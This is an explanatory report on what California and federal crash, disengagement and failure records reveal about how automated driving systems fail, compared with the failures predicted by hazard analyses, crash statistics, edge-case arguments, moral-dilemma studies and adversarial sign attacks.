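# What public records of driverless-car incidents reveal about which AI failures occur

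## Driverless cars and the public records of their failures

A driverless car travels with no human driver in it. Engineers call the software, sensors and computers that drive it an automated driving system (ADS). SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere and always). Systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as ADSs because they do all the driving, at least under stated conditions. Those conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day, make up a system's operational design domain. The driver-assistance systems in many new private cars are Level 2. They can steer and brake at the same time, but the person at the wheel has to supervise throughout. A Level 3 system still needs someone ready to take over when it alerts them, but a Level 4 system doesn't while it is operating inside its domain.

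Level 4 taxis now carry passengers on a large scale. Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly hearing paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The law requires companies like Waymo to report many of their cars' failures to public authorities, which publish much of what they receive. Few other AI systems are subject to such a requirement. No public record of comparable length exists yet for AI agents, which are general-purpose AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

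### One street, five functions

Suppose a driverless taxi is driving on a city street with a 25 mph limit. A delivery van is double-parked in the taxi's lane, a cyclist just ahead is about to pull out around the van, and a car is coming the other way.

The ADS starts with localization, which establishes where the taxi is, usually by matching sensor readings against a detailed stored map. Perception turns the raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser rangefinders) into a list of objects with positions and speeds, here a stationary van, a cyclist and an oncoming car. Prediction estimates what each will do over the next few seconds, for example that the cyclist will probably move left. Planning picks a course of action, such as slowing for the cyclist, waiting for the oncoming car and then passing the van. Control converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats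 many times a second.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), looks for defects in much the same places. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) lists the sensors that locate the vehicle and identify other road users, the algorithms that choose a response, the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to drive), and the software updates that keep changing all of these.

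Companies draw the boundaries between functions differently, and some train one neural network to cover several. The names are still useful for saying where a failure began, because an error in one function carries into the later ones. If perception merges the cyclist with the van behind, prediction has no cyclist to work on, planning treats the gap as free, and control accurately steers into it. A failure mode is a distinct way of going wrong, described by its mechanism, as in this example. An edge case is an unusual situation that a system may handle badly because neither its designers nor its training data covered it, such as a cyclist with a mattress on his back. A regression is a failure that a software change causes in behaviour that used to work, as when an update that makes the taxi wait longer behind buses also leaves it stuck behind the van.

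In many tests, a safety driver sits at the wheel, watches the ADS and takes over when needed. In driverless operation, the taxi can call on remote assistance instead. If the van stays put, someone in an operations centre looks through the taxi's cameras and confirms that it may cross the centre line, while the ADS keeps steering. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses these cars, distinguishes this from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time. When a trip cannot continue, the fallback is a "minimal risk condition", which the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of its current testing rules, defines as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though the car may still be in a traffic lane.

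### California's collision forms and disengagement reports

California legalized testing in 2012. The DMV's first testing rules followed in 2014, and its rules for cars without a driver in April 2018. Companies with test permits had to file two kinds of report.

One was a collision form, due within ten days of any crash that damaged property or hurt someone, even if the damage was only a scrape. The company gave the time and place, the movements of each vehicle, the damage, whether the car was in automated or manual mode, and a short account in its own words. State rules required the form from companies with a testing permit, but not under a deployment permit, which lets a company offer the cars to the public as a commercial service. The California State Assembly paper notes that crash data from deployed fleets reached the DMV anyway.

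The other was the annual disengagement report. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control during a test, and companies had to report those that followed a detected failure of the technology or that safety required. They also reported their test miles and the circumstances and location of each disengagement. The last full set covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. These figures exclude testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as all operation under a deployment permit, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The reports therefore stopped covering a fleet once it entered regular service.

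The department also says that nobody should use the reports to compare companies, and the definition suggests why. It left each company to decide whether safety had required a takeover. If a safety driver grabbed the wheel as a cyclist pulled out, for example, the company judged whether the driver had prevented a collision or interrupted a safe manoeuvre.

### The federal crash order

Since June 2021, NHTSA has collected crash reports nationwide under its Standing General Order (SGO). The order applies to 106 individually named companies as of May 2026, including both manufacturers and operators. Companies that fail to report risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

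The order defines a crash broadly, as any physical impact with another road user or with property that leads, or allegedly leads, to damage, injury or death. A collision between others also counts if the ADS vehicle's braking or steering allegedly contributed to it. An allegation is enough to start the reporting period, since the company must report before it has verified the facts. The order covers any crash in which the ADS was driving at some point in the preceding 30 seconds, so a crash still counts if the system switches off just before impact. In October 2021, a test car from the company Pony.ai hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its ADS shutting down, according to the California State Assembly paper.

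NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, largely kept those definitions but changed the thresholds. In the comparison below, a vulnerable road user is anyone not riding in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

| | Order of June 2021 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious ADS crashes | Death, transport to hospital, tow-away, airbag deployment, or any involvement of a vulnerable road user | Death, transport to hospital, tow-away, airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user |
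| Deadline for these | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days, with later updates only for new information |
| All other ADS crashes | Monthly, whatever the damage | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle was the only one in the crash or struck another vehicle or object |
| Level 2 crashes | Serious crashes only, as above | The same, but without tow-aways |
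| Months with no crash | A report confirming this | No report |

The $1,000 rule matters most for anyone counting crashes, because it means that a fall in monthly reports after June 2025 is not by itself evidence of safer driving. If another driver rolls into the taxi's bumper while it waits behind the van, causing $600 of damage and no injury, the operator would have had to report the crash in May 2025 but not in July. If the taxi clips the van's mirror and causes the same $600 of damage, the operator must still report it. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice answering public comments, NHTSA explains that it meant to screen out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary ADS car, because minor "fender benders" had seldom helped its investigations. It acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary.

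Statistics on human drivers often use a different unit, the police-reportable crash, which state laws generally define by injury or by property damage above a set sum. The federal order still covers some crashes below that threshold, because the operator must report even trivial damage when the ADS vehicle strikes something or crashes alone.

NHTSA publishes the reports monthly. Each entry gives the company, the vehicle, the month, the road surface, the crash partner and a narrative. The company may ask to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. These are the three items from which an outsider could best infer a cause, and Tesla, for one, has withheld narratives. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that carries the data, warns that first reports may be incomplete, that several reports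 may describe one crash, and that companies have sometimes filed Level 2 systems as ADS or the reverse. A maker whose cars automatically transmit data also learns of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, though this distorts the Level 2 figures much more than those for ADS fleets.

More seriously, the order doesn't collect near-misses, mileage or fleet sizes. Mileage is the usual measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which a failure could have happened, and without exposure nobody can turn a count into a rate. The California State Assembly paper gives 927 reported crashes for the twelve months before June 2026, which could come from a dangerous small fleet or a safe large one. NHTSA answers that the order is an early-warning system, not a scorecard, and that the agency can obtain mileage when it investigates. If an investigation or the company's own analysis reveals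 a safety defect, the manufacturer must submit a recall filing to NHTSA that describes the defect, its history and its repair, even if the repair is an over-the-air software update.

The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the reports. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to respond to a federal agency's collection of information from the public if it lacks that approval. OMB last gave a three-year approval on 6 March 2023. In March 2026 NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection, but in its notice of 26 May it asked to reinstate a "previously approved" one. The change suggests that the approval had lapsed in between, which might complicate action against a company that failed to report during the gap. NHTSA asked for three more years with the order unchanged,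 allowed 30 days for comments, and said it was planning a rulemaking to make the order a permanent regulation. OMB appears not to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

### California's rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 California replaced its reporting rules. Crash reports to the DMV now follow the federal pattern for every type of permit, and companies must keep filing them even if the federal government drops its own requirement. Minor collisions without injury, which companies once had to report on the state's collision form, can now be missing from both state and federal records. The law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies have not changed.

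The rules also require four regular reports, and the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists which permit types each one applies to. The first monthly reports were due on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports by 30 September.

| Report | Trigger | Who files, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the ADS from driving reliably, and a person takes over | Tests with a safety driver, monthly; Level 3 cars in deployment, quarterly |
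| Braking event | The car sheds at least 3 m/s, slowing at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | All tests, monthly |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot go on until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless tests, monthly; Level 4 and 5 cars in deployment, quarterly |
| Miles travelled | None; companies report all miles | Tests, monthly; deployment, quarterly |

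The mileage report supplies the exposure data (miles driven) that the federal order lacks. The other three reports have limited coverage. Braking at the minimum of 5 m/s² for half a second reduces speed by only 2.5 m/s, so a stop has to be somewhat harder or longer to qualify, and no stop qualifies on a 25 mph street. Companies file no braking reports for commercial robotaxis. An immobilization report includes how many minutes the car stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, but a car that waits in its lane until a remote assistant guides it past an obstacle doesn't count as immobilized, however long it waits.

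Police officers also create records. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a car in automated mode apparently break a traffic law can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance that states the alleged violation, licence plate, time and place. The manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. In *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a DMV spokesman says the department will review each notice, investigate where necessary and decide on a remedy. But the California State Assembly paper finds that there are no set penalties and that the police are not required to send the DMV a copy, so the department relies on manufacturers to forward complaints about themselves.

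California has replaced the disengagement report with a system-failure report. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old report "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine takeovers, and that commenters had asked for the replacement. This criticism has some merit, but the new report may be too narrow. If a safety driver takes over because software that is running as built has misjudged a cyclist, a company could reasonably say that nothing malfunctioned, and the event would go unreported. The change also ends a series that had run since the middle of the last decade.

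### Every record is a filter

If the taxi's perception system detects the cyclist a second too late, the same failure may or may not be reported, depending on what happens next. If a safety driver intervenes, the event may or may not reach the DMV as a system failure. If the taxi brakes hard and stops in time, no report follows, because of the speed limit. There is also no report if it stops in time but the car behind does $600 of damage to its bumper. If the taxi touches the cyclist, NHTSA receives a report within five days, possibly with the narrative redacted.

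For any one failure mode, then, the expected number of reports is a product of three things:

*reports = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share of failures that leave a report*

The last term depends on the reporting threshold, on who writes the report (nearly always the company whose car failed) and, for anyone sorting reports by cause, on what the company redacts. It also differs between failure modes, so a rare failure can produce more reports than a common one. Suppose that over the same mileage one failure happens 100 times and leaves a report in 5% of cases, while another happens 10 times and leaves one in 90%. The public file then holds five reports of the common failure and nine of the rare one. A count from these records is therefore not based on a random sample of failures, because injury, speed limits, permit types and company judgment affect which ones are reported.

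## The failures that engineers and philosophers expected

Before there were many driverless cars to observe, people had listed ways they might fail. Safety analysts worked from the design of the vehicle, crash researchers from decades of crashes by human drivers, and others from arguments about rare events, thought experiments or attacks staged in the laboratory. Each method tends to turn up the kind of failure it is suited to finding, so it matters how each list was made.

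### Hazard analysis

ISO 26262, the car industry's voluntary standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, requires manufacturers to identify hazards but lets them choose the method. According to guidance from the University of York, brainstorming, checklists and similar techniques are not particularly effective for automated driving, mainly because there are so many situations to consider. Analysts most commonly use other methods, HAZOP and STPA, according to the same guidance.

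HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) came from the chemical industry. Analysts list everything a system is supposed to do, then combine each function with guidewords, short phrases for the ways a function can go wrong. In a 2020 study of automation for city buses, the US Federal Transit Administration used seven: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, when not requested, and stuck.

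One of the functions was to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead by accelerating and braking. Under the guideword "more than intended", the bus brakes harder than the gap requires, and this excessive deceleration is a hazard because it can injure standing passengers. Under "less than intended", the bus brakes too weakly. Under another guideword, "stuck", the bus might keep accelerating after the gap has closed.

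STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, treats a vehicle as a set of controllers and starts from the commands they give to the brakes, steering and engine. A hazard arises when a controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or withholds one that safety requires. Leveson's original guidewords cover four cases: the command is missing, it is itself unsafe, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. The bus study expanded these to six.

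For the same distance-keeping function, the command is a request for more braking. Applying the guideword "provided, but intensity is incorrect" gives an unsafe control action in which the system brakes too hard after the gap has fallen below the set distance. HAZOP identified the same hazard, but in STPA analysts also look for its possible causes. The controller might have the wrong speed for the bus. The perception system might have measured the distance to the vehicle ahead incorrectly. Or the system might have used a braking rate that would be acceptable in a car, where everyone wears a seat belt, but is dangerous in a bus.

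Across nine bus systems, HAZOP produced 235 malfunctions from 55 functions. STPA produced 476 unsafe control actions from 59 commands, with 694 scenarios that could cause them. The analysts could reduce these results to 18 hazards for the whole vehicle because many malfunctions have the same effect on its motion. Two of the 18, moving with a passenger door open and stopping too far from the kerb, were specific to buses. The analysts identified these two when they considered what happens at a bus stop, which suggests how much the results depend on the situations analysts think to include.

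In 2021 Becker, Brewer and Huelsman of the Volpe Center, a US government transport research institute, applied both methods to a generic Level 4 urban robotaxi. According to Khan, LeMaster and Najm's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024), the study identified 42 vehicle-level hazards, which fall into five groups. Three correspond to levels of driving: strategic (such as choosing a route), tactical (choosing a manoeuvre) and operational (steering and braking from moment to moment). The other two are transfers of control and physical hazards such as fire.

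The underlying malfunctions cover every function of the ADS. A sensor may miss an object, detect it only intermittently, or keep reporting the same object. The system may place the car in the wrong lane, misjudge another road user's path, or fail to signal. The analysts also included central locking, power windows and seat-belt detection because a driverless taxi has no driver to manage them.

The list is broad, but it gives no frequencies. The analysts treated each subsystem as a black box and examined the commands passing between subsystems, so "does not detect a dynamic object" covers every reason a neural network might miss a cyclist. ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D by how badly they could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and whether a person could still avert the harm. The grade determines how rigorously engineers must guard against a hazard, but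 it isn't an estimate of how often the failure will happen.

### Harm when nothing has broken

Low sun can blind a camera that is working properly. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because no part has malfunctioned, but a companion standard, ISO 21448, does. It covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which deals with hazards from the limits of a system working as specified or from misuse that a designer could reasonably foresee. ISO published a first version for Levels 1 and 2 in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

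Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied the 2019 version to a generic Level 3 system for motorways. They looked for triggering events, circumstances that expose a limitation. For example, where lane markings are missing, such a system may keep its position by following the car in front. If that car's driver is swerving, the system leaves the lane even though it measures and follows the car's path correctly and every component works as its designers specified. One remedy is to check the leading car's path against surrounding landmarks before following it.

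The study identified 59 triggering events of this kind and another 22 that involved a driver's misuse. For example, the perception system may mistake skid marks for lane lines, a film of water may block the radar, and cameras cannot detect black ice or a crosswind. All 81 events lead to four vehicle-level hazards, such as leaving the lane or changing into an occupied one.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the system handles them safely and whether its designers know about them. Engineers redesign the system or restrict where it may operate to deal with known unsafe scenarios, and they use analysis, simulation and road testing to find unknown ones. The industry experts Becker and colleagues interviewed thought it unlikely that anyone would find them all.

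The authors also gave a formula for the risk that remains when a driver is available as a backup:

*P₁ × [P₂ × P₃ + (1 − P₂) × P₄] ≤ F*

Here P₁ is the probability of meeting a triggering event, and P₂ is the probability that the system does not notice its resulting error. P₃ is the probability that the driver fails to step in when there is no warning, and P₄ is the probability that the driver fails to step in despite a warning. F is the highest acceptable risk. The formula treats these probabilities as independent, which they may not be.

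With nobody at the wheel, P₃ is effectively 1, and P₄ becomes the probability that the car's own fallback fails. Suppose a triggering event occurs once every 10,000 miles and the ADS fails to detect its own error in 1% of cases. Even with a perfect fallback, an uncorrected error then occurs once every million miles. These numbers are invented, and Becker and colleagues note that real ones are not readily available. But the formula helps identify an important kind of failure, in which the car makes an error and doesn't detect it.

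### Scenarios from human crashes

A second approach is to assume that driverless cars will get into the same kinds of dangerous situations as human drivers. Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data*, sorted US crashes involving cars, vans, SUVs and light pickup trucks into 36 scenarios. Each scenario describes what the vehicle was doing and the event that made a crash imminent. In one, the vehicle ahead has stopped, and in another, a driver turns left across the path of an oncoming car.

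The 36 scenarios fall into nine groups: loss of control, road departure, animals, pedestrians, cyclists, lane changes, vehicles travelling in opposite directions, rear-end crashes and crossing paths. In an average year they accounted for 24,534 fatal crashes (94% of the total) and about 5 million police-reported crashes (89%). A developer who tests all 36 would therefore cover most of the situations in which people crash.

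It is less certain that software crashes in those same situations, since the causes differ. An ADS cannot get drunk or fall asleep, but it can fail to recognize a pedestrian whom a sober driver would see. Khan and colleagues cite a federal analysis of 1,183 crash reports from the early 1990s, weighted by severity. It attributed 44% of the crashes to failures of recognition, such as inattention, 23% to poor decisions and 8% to erratic driving. Another 14% came from drivers who were drunk, drowsy or ill, about 8% from slippery roads and 3% from vehicle defects.

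Khan and colleagues expect driverless cars to get into similar pre-crash scenarios as human drivers, but in different proportions and roles. In a rear-end crash, for example, the automated car might more often be the one in front. They wrote this in 2024, when several years of crash reports were already on file, so it deserves less credit as a forecast than the older lists do.

Scenario lists also carry over the gaps in crash statistics. Those statistics exclude near-misses, and they don't include a car that stops in a traffic lane and stays there unless somebody hits it.

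Becker and colleagues also used the federal database of fatal crashes. They combined its variables with other sources to list 210 features a scenario might have, from tollbooths to people lying in the road, as a prompt for brainstorming. Those features form 21,945 pairs and about 1.5 million combinations of three. Many of these combinations can't occur, but far too many remain to test each one on a road.

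### Edge cases and the long tail

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, based an argument on this abundance of possible situations in a presentation to a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018). He compared two imaginary cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once every million miles and are each tested for a billion miles. One faces a small number of fairly common kinds of surprise, while the other faces a very large number of rare kinds.

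| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between occurrences of any one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Distance between surprises before testing | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Surprises during a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | Practically all, each about 10 times | About 1,000, or 1% |
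| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | So long that surprises practically cease | 1.01 million miles |

If a given kind of failure occurs at random once in *m* miles on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in *T* miles of testing is 1 − *e*^(−*T*/*m*). That chance is above 99.99% for the first car, where *T*/*m* is 10, and just under 1% for the second, where *T*/*m* is 0.01. The second car's engineers fix about a thousand real problems, but the car is hardly any safer.

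A real car would probably face both sets at once. It would begin with a surprise every 500,000 miles, half of them from each set. After a billion miles of testing and perfect repairs, the common kinds would be gone, and nearly all the remaining risk would come from situations so rare that each one looks negligible. Statisticians call a distribution with this much weight in rare events heavy-tailed or long-tailed. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warned that the simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work for such a distribution.

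The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show which of the two cars is more like a real one. Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. Incident records provide evidence about whether the tail is heavy. If it is, investigators should keep finding new kinds of failure as mileage grows and should seldom see the same kind twice. If a handful of kinds recur, the first column describes real cars better.

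The answer also depends on what counts as an edge case. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a more recent essay by Koopman, defines it as anything missing or under-represented in a system's training data. That includes ordinary things in unfamiliar combinations. For example, a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding one, but a car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, whereas it should wait for the worker to turn the sign around. The definition also covers common things that happened to be missing from the training data. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

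This definition is useful to engineers because it directs their attention to the training data, but it is too broad to test as a prediction. Koopman accepts that any mistake by a driverless car is by definition an edge case, unless equipment is defective. If so, no incident could count against the claim that edge cases cause the failures. Testing the claim requires using the narrower sense and checking whether the situations in which cars failed were in fact unusual.

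### Dilemmas and deliberate attacks

Philosophers approached driverless cars through the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In it, the driver of a runaway tram can let it kill five people or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Driverless cars seemed to make the problem practical because someone would have to program the choice in advance.

In 2016 researchers at MIT put a version of the trolley problem online as a game called Moral Machine. Players saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, knowing who would die in each case. The groups differed in nine respects, including number, age, sex, social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries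 and territories and estimated how much each attribute raised the chance that players would spare a group. The three strongest preferences were for people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries.

The experiment measured what volunteers thought a car should do when it is certain to kill someone, not how often a car would face such a choice or whether it could recognize one.

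In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues argued that real traffic very rarely leaves a car with only two options, both deadly. The car would also have to detect, in a fraction of a second and with imperfect sensors, that it was in such a situation and who would die. And it would need enough control to choose whom to hit but too little to avoid hitting anyone, although a car with that much control could usually brake. In a follow-up paper in 2021, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues proposed testing cars for "driving common sense" instead, meaning competent and considerate behaviour in ordinary traffic. A car that slows down early when its view is blocked seldom faces such a dilemma.

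The objection is weaker against a milder form of the problem. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, three of the researchers behind Moral Machine, pointed out in 2019 that a car passing between a lorry and a cyclist has to choose how much room to give each. No single pass is a dilemma, but over millions of passes the choice shifts injuries from one group of people to another. A report on one crash could not reveal this effect, which could be seen only in statistics on a large fleet.

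Security researchers worried about people deliberately deceiving the car. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign. To a person it looked like a vandalised stop sign. The researchers had computed the stickers' positions and colours from the inner workings of an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures of signs into categories. They had also tuned the pattern to work from many distances and angles. The classifier labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the tested video frames filmed from a moving car.

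This was strong evidence that an attack could survive printing, changing light and motion. But the target was a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves, and it judged each picture separately. A driverless taxi's detailed stored map may already include the stop sign, and the taxi can compare one frame with the next. The experiment therefore did not show whether a whole car would drive through the junction without stopping, which later researchers studied with commercial vehicles. It also did not show whether anyone outside a laboratory would attempt such an attack.

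### Seven predictions

Taken together, these sources give seven expectations that records of real incidents could support or contradict:

1. Failures will occur in every function of the ADS, and also in parts of the car that have little to do with driving, such as doors and locks.
2. Many harmful failures will involve no broken part. The ADS will misread a situation and then act on its reading as designed, often without detecting the error.
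3. Driverless cars will crash in much the same scenarios as human drivers, but in different proportions and roles.
4. Most serious failures will happen in rare situations. New kinds will keep appearing as mileage grows, and the same kind will seldom recur.
5. Cars will sometimes have to choose whom to harm.
6. People will cause failures by deliberately altering what the sensors see.
7. Lapses in ordinary driving competence will matter far more than moral dilemmas.

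## What disengagement reports show

California's disengagement reports are among the longest-running public records of driverless-car failures. Unlike crash reports, they include failures that a person caught before they led to a crash. Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, listed 69 times when a test driver took over to keep the car safe, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine.

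For each disengagement, the company gave the date, the vehicle, the type of road, and whether the ADS or a person had started the switch to manual control. The California Code of Regulations also required a description of the facts that caused the disengagement. But the DMV offered no list of causes to choose from, so companies wrote their own prompts for their safety drivers, which Khan and colleagues found varied widely in detail. If a driver takes over because the car is about to cut off a cyclist, one company may write that the car misjudged the cyclist's path, another that it failed to yield, and a third only that the operator took over.

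Journalists and campaigners have mostly used the reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement, while researchers have mostly read the descriptions of disengagements to try to learn which functions of the automated driving system fail.

### Miles per disengagement

The last full year of disengagement reports before California replaced them ran from December 2024 to November 2025. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, gives figures for three companies that together drove 4.7 million of the more than 9 million test miles.

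| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Neither this press release nor the California DMV's announcement of the same data breaks the disengagements down by cause.

Nuro's vehicles averaged 646 miles between human takeovers. If takeovers happened at random at that rate, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would pass without one, so the average does not support Consumer Watchdog's headline that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention.

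Comparing the companies is a bigger problem. On these figures, Zoox's cars are three times as reliable as Waymo's and more than 90 times as reliable as Nuro's. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap between Zoox and Waymo. If Zoox's 20 disengagements were random events, its true figure could plausibly be between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement, and even the low end is twice Waymo's figure. But differences between the companies could also have causes unrelated to how well the software drives.

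The number of disengagements depends partly on how cautious the drivers are. Companies typically tell safety drivers to disengage if they have any doubts, but Robohub, a robotics news site, pointed out that what counts as a doubt varies by company and by driver. A company that encourages its drivers to take over early will report more disengagements, but its tests will probably be safer.

Road type matters too, since city streets with pedestrians are much harder to drive than motorways. Companies reported the type of road for each disengagement, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the data do not show how much of the driving took place on each type. Nobody can therefore calculate separate disengagement rates for city streets and motorways. According to Khan and colleagues, city streets made up about 60% of the recorded disengagement locations in 2022 and 24%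 in 2023. The cars may have become better at city driving, or the companies may have done more of their testing on faster roads.

Finally, The Robot Report, another robotics news site, observed that each company decided for itself what to report. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and leaves out the cases that would have ended harmlessly. If two companies run identical cars over the same 10,000 miles and each has ten takeovers, a company that reports all ten scores 1,000 miles per disengagement. A company that simulates them, finds that only one would have ended badly, and reports only that one scores 10,000.

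Waymo's practice is reasonable, because a takeover that prevented nothing is weak evidence of danger. But the simulation's result depends on how the simulated cyclist reacts to the simulated car, and readers of the reports can't check that. The practice also leaves out errors that happened to be harmless, which are useful for learning how a system goes wrong because the same mistake might hurt someone on another street.

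Some companies barely appear in the ranking. Tesla logged no test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). Its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area used human drivers, who operated the cars with Tesla's driver-assistance software. The DMV's reports exclude testing below Level 3, so nothing that went wrong on those rides would count as a disengagement.

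Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. Zoox had one disengagement every 160 miles in 2017, according to The Robot Report, and one about every 1,700 miles in 2019, according to Claims Journal (2020), an insurance trade publication. The rise to more than 60,000 miles per disengagement is so large that some of it probably reflects better driving. But a company can change its routes, its instructions to drivers or its reporting criteria from one year to the next. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles to 646 in a single year, and any of these changes, or worse software, could have contributed.

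Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) reported that Waymo's average rose from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in a single year. Seven years later it was about 19,000. These figures are a poor guide to how much the software improved, because they exclude the miles that Waymo's cars drive in commercial service. The remaining test miles are probably in newer places or newer vehicles, where more goes wrong.

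Robohub called disengagements "a messy statistic". Claims Journal described the published figures as a selective snapshot, but also the only standardized measure of the technology available to the US public. That is probably why people kept quoting them.

### Sorting the descriptions by cause

In 2018, Favarò, Eurich and Nader made an early attempt to analyse the descriptions in disengagement reports from 2014 to 2017, and found the data fragmented. The same year, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues studied 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million test miles. They attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that handled perception, decisions and control.

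Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) extended the period to November 2018. By then, test cars had driven about 3.7 million miles and companies had reported 159,840 disengagements, 30 times as many as in Banerjee and colleagues' data over little more than three times the distance. Two companies caused most of the increase. According to Khan and colleagues' summary of the study, these two wrote "operator takeover" for every disengagement that a person had started. Boggs and colleagues therefore excluded about 147,000 of the two companies' reports. They also removed planned tests, disengagements in parking facilities, cases with no identifiable cause or initiator, and cases where the car had left its operational design domain. This left 5,731 reports, or 3.6% of the total.

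Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2023), whose work Khan and colleagues also summarize, examined whether disengagements in the 2021 reports came from faults, where something had broken, or from functional insufficiencies, where the system was simply not good enough. Functional insufficiency is the idea behind the SOTIF standard. Of more than 2,500 disengagements, they classed 69% as insufficiencies and 14% as faults. Another 9% had no clear cause, and in the remaining 8% the ADS had correctly handed over control without creating a hazard.

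The ratio of about five to one may overstate the difference, because Fu and colleagues counted a fault only when the report clearly claimed one. A driver who sees the car drift out of its lane can't tell whether a steering component failed or the planner chose a bad path.

Half of the insufficiencies concerned how the system represented its surroundings, such as missed objects, detections of objects that weren't there and wrong predictions of movement. Another 43% concerned the planned motion, and 6% concerned traffic rules. Only 1% concerned failing to recognize that conditions were outside the operational design domain.

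*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) covers 39,273 disengagements, mostly from 2019 to 2022. It keeps the uninformative reports in a separate category, "operator takeover", which is the largest.

Khan and colleagues found only 542 distinct descriptions in the 14,778 reports for 2022 and 2023, because companies had reused the same sentences. They sorted the descriptions by hand into the functions of an ADS, plus one category for hardware, software and other system problems and one for causes outside the ADS. They then counted how many reports used each description.

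| Reports from | Reports in the analysis | Most common categories | Hardware, software or system problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 5,731 | Planning 35%, hardware and software 26%, perception 21% | 26% |
| 2021 | Over 2,500 | Functional insufficiencies 69% | 14% |
| 2019–2022 | 39,273 | Operator takeover 39%, planning 17%, environment and other road users 16%, control 16% | 2% |
| 2022–2023 | 14,617 with a known cause | Prediction 24%, planning 21%, perception 17%, system 17% | 17% |

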